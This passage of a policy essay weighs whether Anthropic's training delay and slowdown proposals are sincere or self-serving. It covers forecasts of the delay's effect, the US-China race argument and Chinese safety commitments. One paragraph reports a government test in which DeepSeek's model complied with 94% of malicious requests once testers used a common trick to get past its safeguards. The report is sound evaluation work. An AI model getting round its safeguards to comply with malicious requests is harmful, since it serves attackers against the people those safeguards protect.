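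| A slowdown serves the leaders | Companies favour limits that fall mainly on others, and lose interest if they fall behind | Amodei supports export controls on China, but also limits on Anthropic's own research |

Amodei's support for restricting chip exports to China fits all three explanations, so it does little to show which is right. The quick agreement from rivals is also weak evidence, because a company that is behind benefits when the leader slows down, and agreeing in public requires giving up almost nothing.

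The details of Amodei's legislative proposals are more useful. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages where Amodei argues that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for this. As a rough guess, these positions are twice as likely if the concern is sincere than if it is not, which is 3 decibels of evidence. The estimate is low because a company can ask for strict laws while expecting Congress to pass weaker ones.

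The market's reaction is also slight evidence against self-interest. AI shares fell in the days after the September essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, it announced the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This order would suit a company that wanted investors' money before telling them about a delay, but no public evidence shows when Anthropic made the decision or what it told investors.

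Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of its effect. According to the model used by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expects a larger effect from another experiment Anthropic has announced, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. It estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

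We would expect small steps both from a company that is afraid to slow down alone and from one that wants credit for caution without giving up much. Still, the February policy did not require the delay, because Anthropic had close rivals and no assurance that all of them were careful. Anthropic did more than it had promised in the situation where its promise was weakest, which counts against the idea that a company with a conditional commitment will do only what the commitment requires.

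Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy makes the race worse even if its leaders are sincere. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the practices Anthropic is encouraging are still far from adequate, and that they improve safety too little to justify a faster race.

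Several kinds of conduct would distinguish the explanations better than further essays:

- *Accepting a limit that binds the leader first.* A company that wants only to protect its position should resist a cap that it would reach before its competitors.
- *Calling for restraint after falling behind.* Concern about the danger should survive the loss of a lead, but a wish to preserve the lead would not.
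- *Keeping a delay after a rival launches.* If Anthropic shortened its delay because OpenAI released a better model, fear of rivals would be the best explanation.
- *Letting evaluators publish bad news.* A company that wants a real agreement needs its rivals to believe the evaluators, and they will believe reports that sometimes embarrass it.

### The argument about China

The US government has often treated AI as a race that the country must win. In the week of the September calls, President Trump posted repeatedly about winning it, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed. But Amodei notes that the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its *Accord on Super Intelligence* recommended measures similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. An administration that considered any restraint a gift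 to China would have had little reason to do either.

People who accept that China is a serious rival still disagree about what a Chinese lead would mean. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model does not by itself give a country military superiority, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances.

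The other question is how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead of 6 to 12 months, so the plan works only if export controls slow China down or China agrees to slow down too. Lifland thinks the work will take many years and concludes that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

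Whether China would agree is uncertain. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the September proposal a "Cold War tactic". This is weak evidence about what China would accept in private, because a government that expects to negotiate may still criticise the other side's offer first.

Some Chinese developers do safety work. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, was among the thirteen organisations with a published safety policy in October 2025, though the major Chinese companies were not. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. China also requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots to the public, so its regulators can refuse permission, which American regulators cannot do. However, these assessments deal largely with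 political and other forbidden content.

Test results from the same period were worse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The center is part of a government that wants American companies to win, but DeepSeek's models are free to download, so others can check the result. The figures are more than a year old, and both countries' models have changed since.

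American safety promises therefore depend partly on Chinese developers. If one of them released a sufficiently dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could use its clause about rivals to lower its own safeguards, as long as they remained stronger than the Chinese developer's. Anthropic would have no duty to delay unless it was clearly ahead. An agreement among American companies alone would not change this unless they also rewrote those clauses.
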